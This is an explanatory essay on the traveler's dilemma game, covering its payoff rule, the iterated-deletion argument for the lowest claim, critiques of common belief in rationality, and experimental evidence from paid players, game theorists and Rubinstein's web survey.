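# Level-1 behaviour in the traveler's dilemma: why players claim more than the Nash equilibrium and whether distorted beliefs can keep them there

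## The game, its payoffs and the terms used to analyse it

The traveler's dilemma is a two-player game that the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. Each player names a whole number within a fixed range without knowing the other's choice. Both receive the lower of the two numbers in money, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one also pays a bonus to the other. According to standard game theory, two self-interested players should both name the lowest number allowed. When the bonus is small, most people instead name a number near the top of the range, and they earn far more than they would if both named the lowest. The game interests economists partly because it is a simplified model of price wars, in which rival firms undercut each other step by step until both are worse off.

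One explanation for the high numbers is that people reason only a little about each other. A level-1 player expects the other to name some obvious number without thinking strategically, and picks whatever earns the most against it. If the obvious number is 100, the top of the range, 99 earns the most. *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (Heller and Winter, 2019) therefore says that two players both naming 99 is consistent with level-1 behaviour.

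### The story and the payoff rule

Basu retold his story in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. Lucy and Pete fly home from a remote Pacific island with identical antiques, and the airline damages both. The airline's manager is willing to compensate them but doesn't know what the antiques cost, and he expects the travelers to inflate the price if he simply asks. So he has each of them write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100, without conferring. If the numbers match, he takes that as the true price and pays it to each. If they differ, he takes the lower number as the true price and assumes the traveler who wrote the higher one is cheating. He pays both the lower number, plus $2 for the traveler who wrote it and minus $2 for the other. For example, if Lucy writes 46 and Pete writes 100, Lucy gets $48 and Pete gets $44.

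Once the rule is in place the antiques drop out. What they really cost affects nobody's payment, and Moro, Auday and Tohmé (2018), in *On Rationality in the Traveler's Dilemma*, give an abstract version of the game that leaves them out altogether. Call the number a player names a claim, the lowest permitted claim m, the highest M, and the bonus R. A player who claims a while the other claims b receives

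- a + R if a is lower than b,
- a if the two claims are equal,
- b − R if a is higher than b.

*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues, 2023) uses this general form, with any range of non-negative whole numbers and any R greater than 1.

For a given lower claim, the size of the higher claim does not affect either traveler's payoff. If Lucy claims 46, Pete gets $44 whether he claims 47 or 100. The bonus only moves money from one traveler to the other, so the manager always pays out twice the lower claim, here $92. Lucy and Pete's combined payoff is therefore highest when both claim M, and it drops by two dollars for each dollar the lower claim is below M.

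### Strategies, beliefs and best replies

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. Here each player moves once without knowing the other's move, so a strategy is either a single claim or a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to several claims. A belief is a player's view of what the other will do, and it can also be a single claim or a set of probabilities. A best reply to a belief is a choice that earns the most, on average, given that belief.

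Suppose Lucy is certain that Pete will claim b. If she claims more than b, she gets b − R, and if she matches him, she gets b. If she claims less, she gets her own claim plus R, so her best reply is b − 1, which pays b − 1 + R and beats matching by R − 1. R has to be greater than 1 because with a bonus of exactly 1, undercutting would pay no more than matching. If Pete claims m, the lowest claim allowed, Lucy cannot undercut him. Matching pays m and anything higher pays m − R, so her best reply is m.

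The table shows Lucy's payment in dollars for selected claims in Basu's version, with R = 2. Bold type marks her best reply to each of Pete's claims.

| Lucy claims | Pete claims 2 | 3 | 4 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **2** | **4** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | **5** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 97 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **99** | 99 | 99 |
| 98 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 98 | **100** | 100 |
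| 99 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 | 99 | **101** |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 | 97 | 100 |

The last column shows that when claims are high, a player loses little by missing the best reply. Against a claim of 100, the best reply earns $101 and matching earns $100, while claiming 2 earns only $4.

Usually Lucy will not be certain what Pete will claim. Suppose she thinks he will claim 100 with probability p and will otherwise claim 2. If she claims 99, she earns $101 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 101p dollars. If she claims 2, she earns $4 or $2, an average of 2 + 2p dollars. Claiming 99 is better whenever p is greater than 2/99, or about 2%, so claiming 2 is better only if she is more than roughly 98% sure that Pete will claim 2.

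### Dominated claims and the Nash equilibrium

Some claims can be ranked without any belief about what the other player will do. One claim strictly dominates another if it pays more whatever the other player claims. It weakly dominates the other if it never pays less and pays more in at least one case. In the bottom two rows of the table, 99 weakly dominates 100. The two pay the same against any claim of 98 or lower. Against 99, a claim of 99 pays $99 and a claim of 100 pays $97; against 100, they pay $101 and $100. A player who cares only about money therefore has no reason to prefer 100.

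In the full game, 100 is the only dominated claim. Every claim from 2 to 99 is the single best reply to the claim one above it, so no other claim does at least as well against every claim the opponent might make. Moro and colleagues call 2 the only undominated option, but that is true only after a player has deleted 100, then 99, which 98 dominates once 100 is gone, and so on down to 3.

Heller and Winter note the stronger fact that 100 is not a best reply to any strategy, even a mixed one. The reason depends on the highest claim that the other player makes with positive probability. If that claim is 99 or 100, claiming 99 earns more on average than claiming 100. If it is lower, matching it earns more than claiming 100, because the two choices pay the same against anything below it and matching pays R more against the claim itself. So no belief about the other player makes 100 the most profitable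 claim. A player who firmly believes that the other will claim 100 does best by claiming 99.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can earn more by changing strategy alone. The pair (2, 2), with Lucy's claim written first, is an equilibrium. Each player gets $2 and would get nothing by switching to any other claim, because it would be higher than the other player's. The pair (100, 100) is not an equilibrium, because Lucy gets $100 but could get $101 by switching to 99 while Pete stays at 100. At any pair of equal claims above 2, either player can gain by undercutting the other in the same way. If the claims are unequal, the player with the higher claim can always gain R by lowering it to match the other.

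That leaves (2, 2) as the only equilibrium in which each player makes a definite claim, and letting players randomise over claims does not add another. The result is the same whatever the size of R, according to Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2014), a classroom introduction to the game. In equilibrium Lucy and Pete each receive $2, which is $98 less than if both had claimed 100.

### How the game differs from a prisoner's dilemma

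In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind, both players also forgo a good outcome for the sake of individual gain. Police question two suspects separately, and each can incriminate the other or keep silent. Each does better by incriminating the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both incriminate each other. Basu explains in Scientific American that the traveler's dilemma has the same structure if the manager allows only the claims 2 and 3. If Pete claims 3, Lucy gets $4 by claiming 2 and $3 by claiming 3. If Pete claims 2, she gets $2 by claiming 2 and nothing by claiming 3. Claiming 2 is better either way, so both claim 2 and get $2 each when they could have had $3 each. Basu remarks that this is not a real dilemma, because each player has an unequivocally correct choice.

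With the full range of claims, no claim is best against everything the other player might do. A claim of 2 is Lucy's best reply if Pete claims 2 or 3, but if he claims anything from 4 to 100, she does better with a higher number. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can be wrong about the other and still make the same choice, but in the traveler's dilemma the choice depends on what the player expects. Heller and Winter describe this as a form of strategic complementarity, in which a player's best reply rises with the claim she expects from the other. Both games also have what Heller and Winter call positive spillovers, meaning that a player never loses when the other moves to a higher claim (or, in the prisoner's dilemma, from incriminating to silence).

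*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) presents the traveler's dilemma as a generalisation of the prisoner's dilemma to many strategies, because deleting all but the lowest two claims leaves a prisoner's dilemma. This describes the bottom of the range accurately but the rest poorly. Ramírez and colleagues make a finer comparison by examining the game that remains when players are restricted to any two claims. If the two claims are less than R apart, it is a prisoner's dilemma. If they are further apart, it is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the other and both matching pairs are equilibria. At a distance of exactly R, matching the higher claim and undercutting it pay the same. With only 2 and 100 available, for example, Lucy's best reply to 100 is 100, which pays $100 where 2 would pay $4, and her best reply to 2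 is 2.

With R = 2, only neighbouring claims form a prisoner's dilemma. A player choosing between 100 and 99 has a reason to claim 99, but one choosing between 100 and 2 has a strong reason to claim 100 if the other player is likely to do the same. With a larger bonus, more pairs of claims form a prisoner's dilemma.

### The versions that researchers use

Theorists and experimenters have changed the range, the bonus and the stakes while keeping the rule. Basu's version runs from 2 to 100 with a bonus of 2, and Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jorg Naeve used it in an experiment with members of the Game Theory Society. Heller and Winter replace the antiques with lost suitcases and start the range at 1. These changes make little difference to the analysis, but a player who claims more than 1 against a claim of 1 loses a dollar, whereas the worst payoff in Basu's version is zero.

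In Scientific American, Basu describes two experiments that used other versions of the game. Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt had students at the University of Virginia play for real money, with claims between 80 and 200 cents and a bonus that varied from 5 to 80 cents. Ariel Rubinstein ran the game on the web with claims from 180 to 300 imaginary dollars and a bonus of $5.

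| Range of claims | Bonus R | Equilibrium claim | Best reply to the top claim | Chance of meeting the top claim above which that reply beats the equilibrium claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 100 | 2 | 2 | 99 | 2% |
| 1 to 100 | 2 | 1 | 99 | 2% |
| 80 to 200 | 5 | 80 | 199 | 4% |
| 80 to 200 | 80 | 80 | 199 | 40% |
| 180 to 300 | 5 | 180 | 299 | 4% |

The last column repeats the earlier calculation for a player who expects the other to claim either M or m. In general, the break-even probability is R / (M − m − 1 + R). With a bonus of 5, the Virginia game and Rubinstein's are the same except that one of them adds 100 to every payment, so best replies cannot explain any difference in how people play them, though the stakes, the setting or the players might.

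In the Virginia design, the equilibrium claim is 80 at every bonus, but the break-even probability rises from 4% to 40% as the bonus rises from 5 to 80 cents. A player who thinks the other has a 20% chance of claiming 200 and will otherwise claim 80 does better claiming 199 than 80 when the bonus is 5 cents, but better claiming 80 when the bonus is 80 cents.

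## The argument for the lowest claim, premise by premise

In Scientific American, Basu presents the argument for 2 as a train of thought. Lucy first thinks of writing 100. Then she sees that 99 would bring her $101 if Pete writes 100, and that Pete will see this too, so she moves to 98, and so on down to 2. These steps all happen in Lucy's reasoning, since each player writes a single number once. In the more exact version, game theorists delete the claims that no rational player would make, look at the smaller game that remains, and repeat the deletion until no more claims can be removed.

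In this argument, a rational player cares only about her own money and chooses a best reply to her belief about the other player, however odd that belief is. Lucy is rational, for example, if she claims 41 because she is convinced that Pete will claim 42.

### Ninety-eight deletions

No belief about Pete makes 100 the most profitable claim, so a rational Lucy does not claim 100. This step needs no assumption about how Pete reasons. If Lucy believes that Pete is rational, she is sure that he will not claim 100 either, so she in effect faces a game with claims from 2 to 99. The same reasoning then excludes 99. If she also believes that Pete believes her to be rational, she is sure that he has excluded 99 too, and she can exclude 98. Each further exclusion needs one more layer of belief.

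| What the argument assumes, on top of the rows above | Claim excluded | Highest claim left |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy is rational | 100 | 99 |
| She believes that Pete is rational | 99 | 98 |
| She believes that Pete believes that she is rational | 98 | 97 |
| She believes that Pete believes that she believes that he is rational | 97 | 96 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| The 97th layer of belief | 3 | 2 |

If the players have too few layers of belief, the argument stops before it reaches the lowest claim. For example, if Lucy's beliefs go no further than the third row, she can rationally claim 97. She expects Pete to claim 98 because she thinks he expects her to claim 99, and she thinks he expects this because he believes she expects him to claim 100. Every choice in this chain is a best reply except the imagined claim of 100 at its end. When the claims run from 80 to 200 or from 180 to 300, the full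 argument takes 120 deletions and 119 layers of belief.

Common belief in rationality means that both players are rational, both believe that both are, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. Basu and many others refer instead to common knowledge, which also requires the beliefs to be true. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) contains a proof that in any finite game where rationality is common knowledge, the players' choices survive the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies.

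### Weak and strict dominance

Strict dominance matters here, but some accounts of the game use weak dominance. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, observe that 99 weakly dominates 100 and describe the whole argument as repeatedly deleting weakly dominated claims. That procedure ends at 2, but common belief in rationality doesn't justify it in general, because a weakly dominated choice can still be a best reply to some belief. If Lucy could choose only between 99 and 100, and was sure that Pete would claim 50, she would get $48 either way and could rationally choose 100. In the full game, she could get $51 by claiming 49. Claiming 100 is irrational because claims below 99 are available, so the argument for deleting 100 has to include them.

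No single claim strictly dominates 100, but a mixed strategy can. Bavly (2017), in *Uncertainty in the traveler's dilemma*, allows for this by defining a strictly dominated strategy as one that does worse than some other strategy or mixture of strategies, whatever the opponent does. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* gives the example of a player who nearly always claims 99 and very occasionally claims 2. The example is wrong, because this mixture does worse than 100 against every claim from 7 to 98. If Lucy claims 2 one time in a hundred, she averages $47.56 against a claim of 50, while claiming 100 would earn her $48.

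One mixture that beats claiming 100 uses every claim from 2 to 99. Lucy makes each claim three times as often as the one below it, so she claims 99 about two-thirds of the time, 98 about two-ninths of the time, and so on down. If Pete claims 100, she averages $100.50, compared with the $100 she would get by claiming 100. If he claims 99, she averages $99.17 instead of $97, and if he claims 98, she averages $96.72 instead of $96. Her advantage shrinks as Pete's claim falls further, but it never reaches zero.

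The same weights work for any larger bonus, and they have to rise more steeply only if R is about 1.5 or less. A suitable mixture exists whenever R is greater than 1 because, in a two-player game, a strategy is a best reply to some belief exactly when no other strategy, pure or mixed, strictly dominates it. David Pearce published this lemma in 1984, and Brandl and Brandt (2026) use it as a starting point in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*. It follows that deleting strictly dominated claims is the same procedure as deleting claims that are never a best reply.

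### Why other solution concepts also give 2

Game theorists call a choice rationalizable if it survives the repeated deletion of choices that are not a best reply to any belief about the other player's remaining choices. In the traveler's dilemma, only a claim of 2 survives. The game therefore has only one Nash equilibrium, even when players may randomise, because players in an equilibrium use only claims that are best replies to the other's strategy, and the deletions never remove such claims.

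Theorists devised refinements of Nash equilibrium, which add further conditions, to choose among equilibria when a game has several. A perfect equilibrium, for example, must withstand the possibility of rare mistakes. The traveler's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, and it meets such conditions because a player who moves away from it alone loses R. Basu lists strict, perfect and strong equilibrium among the concepts that predict (2, 2). Strong equilibrium does not belong on the list if it has its usual meaning, which is that no group of players can gain by changing strategy together. Lucy and Pete would both gain by moving together from 2 to 100, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

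Advice from a mediator does not help either. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of claims at random and privately tells each player which one to make, and neither player can gain by disobeying. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* notes that (2, 2) is the only correlated equilibrium. The result changes if players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the advice. The mediator can then toss a coin between (100, 100) and (98, 98), which pays each player $99 on average, and no fixed claim earns more against a player who follows the advice. Commitment has a similar effect. If Lucy can publicly bind herself to claim 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability, Pete's best reply is 99, and each of them averages $98.33. In both cases a player gives up the freedom to undercut at the last moment, which the deletion argument requires.

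The argument does not depend on the size of the bonus. Raising R from 2 to 50 increases what a player gains by undercutting instead of matching, and by matching instead of exceeding, but reverses neither comparison, so the same claims are eliminated in the same order.

### How certain the players have to be

The size of the bonus, R, does affect how safely a player can rely on the conclusion. Suppose the opponent will claim either M or m. If claims range from 2 to 100 and the bonus is 2, M − 1 is a better claim than m once the chance of meeting M is just over 2%. If claims range from 180 to 300 and the bonus is 180, that chance has to be about 60%.

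Under common belief in rationality, the chance that the other player claims M is exactly zero, because the first deletion removes M. With a bonus of 180, that premise can be badly wrong and the lowest claim will still be the better of the two, but with a bonus of 2, even a small error can make the lowest claim the worse one.

The 2% figure assumes that the other player claims either 100 or 2. If he might also claim something in between, a smaller chance of 100 can be enough to justify a high claim. Suppose Lucy thinks Pete will claim 2 with probability 94.5%, 50 with probability 5%, and 100 with probability 0.5%. If she claims 2, she averages $2.11. If she claims 49, to undercut the 50, she averages about $2.81. Her best reply is 99, which averages about $2.91. The 5% chance of 50 makes it worth claiming more than 2, and the 0.5% chance of 100 is then enough to make 99 better than 49.

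Theorists usually model approximate common belief in rationality by replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least p" at every layer, a method Morris (1999) examines in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. Hu (2007), in *On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality*, worked out which choices this weaker premise permits. Germano and Zuazo-Garin (2015) report in *Bounded Rationality and Correlated Equilibria* that Hu showed these choices approach the rationalizable ones as p approaches 1.

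In the traveler's dilemma, p must be extremely close to 1 for this to help. If p is 99.5%, Lucy's belief in the last example meets the standard, since only a claim of 100 would show Pete to be irrational, and that belief justifies her claiming 99. A player who expects 99 can justify 98, a player who expects 98 can justify 97, and so on down the range. So even if both players are rational, each is 99.5% sure that the other is, and each is equally sure of every further layer, they can exclude only the claim of 100.

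Bavly obtained a related result by keeping the players rational but making them slightly unsure which claims the rules allow. The sensitivity of the outcome to this doubt grows exponentially with the range of claims. He notes that this fits the intuition that the equilibrium is harder to accept when the range is wide.

Mounir, Perea and Tsakas (2018), in *Common belief in approximate rationality*, relax a different premise and let players believe that their opponents may settle for slightly less than the best available payment. The argument fails even if players tolerate a loss of only $1. A player who expects a claim of 100 gives up $1 by claiming 100 herself, so if both players tolerate that loss and believe the same of each other, (100, 100) is consistent with all their beliefs.

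Brandl and Brandt reach the same conclusion without the long series of beliefs. They ask which choices are plausible in a game and in every smaller game made by removing choices. One of their conditions, which they call inheritance, is that plausible choices remain plausible once the implausible ones are removed. Another is that every plausible choice must be a best reply to some belief. Together, these conditions leave only rationalizable choices. In the traveler's dilemma, 100 is implausible from the start. Once 100 is removed, 99 is no longer a best reply to any belief, so by inheritance it was never plausible. The same reasoning rules out each lower claim in turn until only 2 is left.

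But a player who claims 99 can answer that she chose it because Pete might claim 100. If 100 were removed from the list, she would lose that reason, so she would expect her choice to change. Inheritance rules out such reasoning by assumption, and anyone who doubts that Lucy and Pete share 97 layers of belief can equally doubt that they share this view of plausibility.

### Basu's paradox of "large numbers"

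Basu accepts every step of the deletion argument but rejects its conclusion. In the 1994 paper that introduced the game, he wrote that "all intuition seems to militate against all formal reasoning" in it. In Scientific American, he imagines two players who are clever, ruthless and interested only in money, and he expects that most such players would still choose large numbers, perhaps in the 90s. He therefore does not think that poor reasoning or kindness fully explains the conflict between intuition and formal reasoning.

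Basu concludes that the set of large numbers that ruthless people might logically choose is not well defined. Suppose each player expects the other to claim something from 90 to 99. Then neither should claim 99, because 98 does at least as well against every number in that set. Both can work this out, so the set shrinks to 90 to 98, and the same reasoning then rules out 98. Eventually only 90 is left, but the best reply to 90 is 89, which is outside the original set.

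His example generalizes. Suppose both players expect only claims from a set that includes a number above 2. The highest claim in the set is not a best reply to any such expectation, so a rational player would not make it. The only set without this problem is the one that contains 2 alone. This is another way of describing rationalizability. The problem comes from requiring players to expect only rational claims, not from the vagueness of the word "large".

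Without that requirement, a player can easily act on a vague expectation. If Lucy thinks that Pete is equally likely to claim each number from 90 to 99, her best replies are 95 and 96, which both average $93.30. Basu says that he would play a large number, "perhaps 95", expecting something similar from his opponent, and that both would ignore the argument for going one lower. He sees a kind of "meta-rationality" in this, because two players who reject the formal logic both do well. But his choice is an ordinary best reply to a rough forecast. A claim of 95 is harder to justify when each player knows that the other will claim 95, because then 94 pays $96 and 95 pays $95.

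Dekel and Gul give a general answer to such paradoxes in *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, arguing that critics mistake the conclusions of an analysis for assumptions about behaviour. One of their examples is the argument that players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because both will clearly end up doing the same thing. The same answer applies to Basu's proposal. Lucy may correctly predict that Pete will choose much as she does, but her choice does not cause his. If he is going to claim 95, he will still do so if she claims 94.

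Basu blames the assumption of common knowledge of rationality. In Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, he compares it to the universal set, a set containing everything, which early set theorists took for granted until they traced several paradoxes to it. He points out that in some games with several rounds, a player can make a move that is incompatible with the assumption. The traveler's dilemma has only one round, so this conflict cannot arise. The assumption is consistent here, and the objection has to be that it is unrealistic.

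### The defence of the theory

Many game theorists would agree that this premise is unrealistic but deny that this is a problem for game theory. Adam Brandenburger of New York University argued this in a letter that appears in Scientific American's *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory*. He wrote that game theory is more than Nash equilibrium and that the conditions that lead players to an equilibrium are stringent. He concluded that high claims conflict with Nash equilibrium but not with game theory. He and Robert Aumann had worked out such conditions in 1995. In a two-player game, it is enough for each player to know that the other is rational and what the other expects. Lucy and Pete would then not need 97 layers of belief, but each would have to know what the other expects, and the manager has forbidden them to confer.

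His reply is right about rationality but overstates the gap between common belief in rationality and equilibrium in this game. In many games, players with common belief in rationality can still make choices that don't form an equilibrium, but in the traveler's dilemma that belief already leads them to claim 2. Reconciling high claims with the theory therefore requires dropping more than the assumption that each player knows the other's forecast. Either some players are not maximising their own money, or they do not fully believe that others are, or the belief fails at some higher level.

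The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes two uses of a solution such as (2, 2), as a recommendation to players and as a prediction of what they will do. The deletion argument supports the recommendation only for a player who has the beliefs it assumes. The entry also notes that the theory allows players to believe that others will choose irrationally. A rational player with such a belief chooses her best reply to it, which is a high claim if she expects most people to claim high numbers. If Lucy is sure only of her own rationality, she can rule out 100, but she has to forecast what Pete will do to choose among the other 98 claims.

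## What people claim when they play once

To forecast what Pete will do, Lucy would want to know how people play. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which each person plays once, so nobody can learn from earlier rounds or build trust with a partner. In these experiments, most people claim the lowest number or something near it when the bonus is large. People claim high numbers when the bonus is small, and the most common claim is then often the highest number allowed, although no belief about the other player makes that claim the most profitable one.

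An explanation of one of these facts may not explain another. For example, if every player expected the other to claim 100 and made the best reply, they would all claim 99. This would explain the first fact but not the third.

### Small and large bonuses

In 2001, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published a comparison of two bonuses in a game with claims from 180 to 300 cents. Each of 50 paid participants played once with a bonus of 5 cents and once with a bonus of 180 cents, in varying order and with other games in between. The equilibrium claim is 180 in both versions. With the 180-cent bonus, close to 80% of the players claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. Goeree and Holt reported that about the same share claimed 300 with the 5-cent bonus, and the average was 280.

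That last share includes claims slightly below 300 as well as claims of exactly 300, because Goeree and Holt grouped claims in bands of ten cents. Rubinstein's 2007 paper *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning* gives a finer breakdown of the same 50 answers. Half of the players claimed exactly 300, and another 24% claimed between 295 and 299.

If 80% of players claimed 180 when the bonus was large, and the overall average was 201, the remaining fifth must have averaged about 280. This suggests that most players claimed the minimum while a minority stayed close to the maximum, rather than everyone lowering their claims a little.

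Most players chose sensibly, given what the others did. With the large bonus, anyone who claimed more than 180 earned nothing when paired with one of the 80% who claimed 180, so any higher claim would have averaged no more than 96 cents, compared with about 216 for a claim of 180. With the small bonus, a claim of 180 would have averaged only 185 cents, compared with at least 267 for a claim of 299.

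Standard theory predicts the behaviour of most players in the large-bonus version, but this is weak support for the deletion argument, which predicts the same claim when the bonus is 5 cents. A cautious player can also reach 180 without making any of the 120 deletions or thinking about common belief in rationality. With a bonus of 180, claiming 180 guarantees at least 180 cents, while claiming more risks getting nothing. When the bonus is 5, a player who claims more gives up at most 5 cents of that guarantee.

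The sample was small, at fifty people, but the same people produced both averages, which are 79 cents apart. Other researchers have found the same pattern. Moro and colleagues list several studies in which players facing a large bonus tended to claim low numbers, and the lowest claim was the most common. In one of these, by Capra and her co-authors, people played repeatedly.

In Basu's rule, the reward for claiming less than the other player equals the penalty for claiming more. Moro and colleagues also report a 2012 experiment that sharply raised either the reward or the penalty and left the other unchanged. Players tended to claim low numbers in both cases.

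The effect of a larger penalty is easy to explain, but the effect of a larger reward is less obvious. Suppose Lucy thinks that Pete will claim either 100 or 2, and she is choosing between 99 and 2. She collects the reward with either choice if Pete claims 100 and with neither if he claims 2, so its size makes no difference to her decision. It starts to matter if she thinks Pete might claim 50, because then 2 would win the reward and 99 would not. So people who claim less when only the reward goes up are probably allowing for claims in the middle of the range, or they expect the larger reward to tempt the other player to claim less.

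In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca gave each player a separate reward and penalty and changed one player's terms independently of the other's. When both players' terms changed together, the change in a player's own terms accounted for the whole effect on that player's claims. But raising only the other player's reward and penalty also lowered claims, at least when a player's own reward and penalty were low. Lucy's payments do not depend on Pete's terms, so if she claims less when his terms change, either she expects him to claim less or she cares about how much he earns.

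### Game theorists as players

*Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (Becker, Carter and Naeve, 2005) provides the best evidence that high claims don't simply come from misunderstanding the game. Becker, Carter and Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society, almost all of them professional game theorists, to play Basu's version of the game, and 51 people took part. Each submitted either a single claim or a mixed strategy, which was played against the strategies of the other 50.

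The players also had to state what they believed about their opponents' average strategy, by giving a probability to each of the 99 possible claims. According to *Real-life strategies*, a student summary of the experiment, there was a separate prize for accurate beliefs. For the game itself, the researchers drew one player at random and paid that person 20 times their average payoff. The winner had averaged about $85 and received $1,700.

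Six people submitted mixed strategies. The other 45 each named a single number, and their claims can be reconstructed from the counts in Scientific American and *Iterated Regret Minimization*.

| Claim | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 to 89 | 4 |
| 90 to 94 | 5 |
| 95 to 99 | 23 |
| 100 | 10 |

The four claims between 3 and 89 included 31, 49 and 70, so Moro and colleagues slightly overstate the pattern when they say that everyone who avoided both ends of the range chose a number in the 80s or 90s. But 38 of the 45 claimed 90 or more.

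The equilibrium claim of 2 earned the least, averaging $3.92. It pays $2 against another claim of 2 and $4 against any higher claim. The average was 8 cents below $4, as one would expect if each of the three players who claimed 2 met the other two among 50 opponents. This implies that the players with mixed strategies gave 2 almost no weight. The best claim was 97, which averaged $85.09.

The prize gave players a good reason to avoid claiming 2 but very little reason to avoid 100. Moving from 2 to 97 raised a player's average payoff by about $81, which was worth more than $1,600 to the person drawn for the prize, or about $32 before the draw, when each player had one chance in 51. For each of the ten players who claimed 100, moving to 99 would have added 18 cents to the average payoff because of the nine others at 100, plus 4 cents for each opponent at 99. Even if every claim from 95 to 99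 had been 99, the move would have been worth less than a dollar before the draw.

Even so, these players knew what a dominated strategy was. Becker and colleagues thought that a lack of common knowledge of rationality might lead rational players to choose numbers other than 2, but could not explain a claim of 100. In a passage that Moro and colleagues quote, Becker and colleagues wrote that "there is no hope to explain s = 100 being played". This is right for players who want only to maximise their own money, since some mixed strategy beats 100 whatever the opponent does. But some of the ten may have wanted something else, or thought the difference too small to bother with. For the other players, Becker and colleagues proposed a model in which people are unsure what type of opponent they face.

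Hardly anyone who stated a belief expected opponents to claim 2. Of the 47 experts who stated one, 17 played a strategy that matched what they expected opponents to play on average, according to *Real-life strategies*. The summary concludes that some of the other 30 deliberately avoided the average strategy to earn more. They may have, but a mismatch does not show that a player chose the best reply.

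In this game only the equilibrium claim of 2 is a best reply to itself, so a player who claimed anything else and expected opponents to do the same was not making a best reply to his own belief. At most three of the 17 experts whose forecasts matched their own choices can have claimed 2. If the matches were exact, at least 14 experts could have earned more, by their own forecasts, with a different choice. They may have cared little about the extra money, which was often a dollar or two before the multiplication by 20, or they may have chosen a strategy first and then assumed that others would think the same way.

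The experiment makes it hard to attribute high claims to confusion, but it is not a clean test of how experts play when the game is new to them. Moro and colleagues point out that the invitation included Basu's 1994 paper. In it, Basu presents the argument for claiming 2 and argues that intuition rejects it, so anyone who read the paper had a reason to expect high claims from others who had read it too. The 51 players also volunteered, and people who enjoy paradoxes may have been more likely to do so.

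### The top number and the numbers just below it

Rubinstein had a much larger sample. Between 2002 and 2004 he gave a public lecture about John Nash at nine universities, and he asked the people who planned to attend, mostly students and faculty, to answer questions on a website beforehand. One question was his version of the traveler's dilemma, with claims from 180 to 300 imaginary dollars. Game theory teachers in many countries also gave their students this question through the site.

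Scientific American reports around 2,500 answers, the same round figure Rubinstein gives for his lecture audiences as a whole. His results for this game cover 2,985 people from the lectures and 1,573 students in courses. The table shows these results alongside those of Goeree and Holt's 50 paid players, who had the same range and bonus in cents. Rubinstein recorded the times without telling anyone, and the table gives the medians in seconds.

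| Claim | Paid players | Lecture audiences | Time | Course students | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 8% | 13% | 87 | 20% | 99 |
| 181 to 294 | 18% | 14% | 70 | 17% | 79 |
| 295 to 299 | 24% | 17% | 96 | 16% | 118 |
| 300 | 50% | 55% | 72 | 46% | 80 |
| Number of people | 50 | 2,985 | | 1,573 | |

Fewer than one in seven people in the lecture audiences claimed 180, and more than half claimed 300. Course students claimed 180 more often. Some may have worked out that answer themselves, but Rubinstein suspects that others were remembering what they had learned about the game.

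He takes the paid and unpaid answers to be similar, and they are, as far as a sample of 50 people can show. In that sample 50% claimed 300, so by the usual margin of error the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Paying people could therefore raise or lower the share by ten percentage points without the comparison revealing it. The paid players also had little at stake, since nobody could earn more than $3.04 from the game. The comparison is some evidence that people do not claim 300 merely because the money is imaginary, but it cannot show what they would do if they could really win or lose $300.

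Rubinstein used response times to study how people arrived at their answers. He measured the time from when the server received a request for the question to when it received the answer, so the times include reading the rules. In the lecture audiences, people who claimed 295 to 299 took a median of 96 seconds, compared with 72 for those who claimed 300 and 70 for those who claimed 181 to 294. (Scientific American gives these as averages.) Course students were slower in all three groups, but the order was the same.

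He reads 300 as an instinctive response and thinks people who claimed 181 to 294 chose more or less arbitrarily. He attributes claims of 295 to 299 to strategic reasoning, in which a player who expects 300 claims 299, and one who expects 299 claims 298. The response time for 180 falls between those for the instinctive and strategic claims, perhaps because some people who claimed 180 calculated the equilibrium and others already knew it.

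The response times are only partly a test of this reading, although Scientific American presents them as one. Rubinstein acknowledges "a certain amount of 'reverse engineering'" in this game, because he used the times to help decide which claims were instinctive and which were reasoned. The times also do not separate an instinctive claim of 300 from an arbitrary claim of 240, since both were quick. People who claimed slightly less than the maximum did tend to take longer than people who claimed the maximum, as one would expect if the first group had worked something out and many in the second had not. But this compares different people, and those who answer slowly may differ in other ways from those who answer fast.

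The band from 295 to 299 also needs careful interpretation because it can combine different amounts of reasoning. A claim of 299 takes one step of reasoning from 300, and a claim of 295 takes five, unless the player just liked a round number. Rubinstein found large differences in response time within a band in another game, where he asked people to guess two-thirds of the average guess in their class, from 0 to 100. Those who guessed 22, which is about what one gets by starting from 50 and taking two-thirds twice, took a median of 157 seconds. Those who guessed 20, 21, 23, 24 or 25 took a median of 80. Earlier researchers had grouped all these guesses together and attributed them to the same reasoning.

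A large share of players may have claimed 300 because doing so cost them almost nothing. Against Goeree and Holt's players, someone who claimed 300 instead of 299 would have lost only 2 or 3 cents on average. A player might see that 299 is better and not care, or might not look hard enough to see it.

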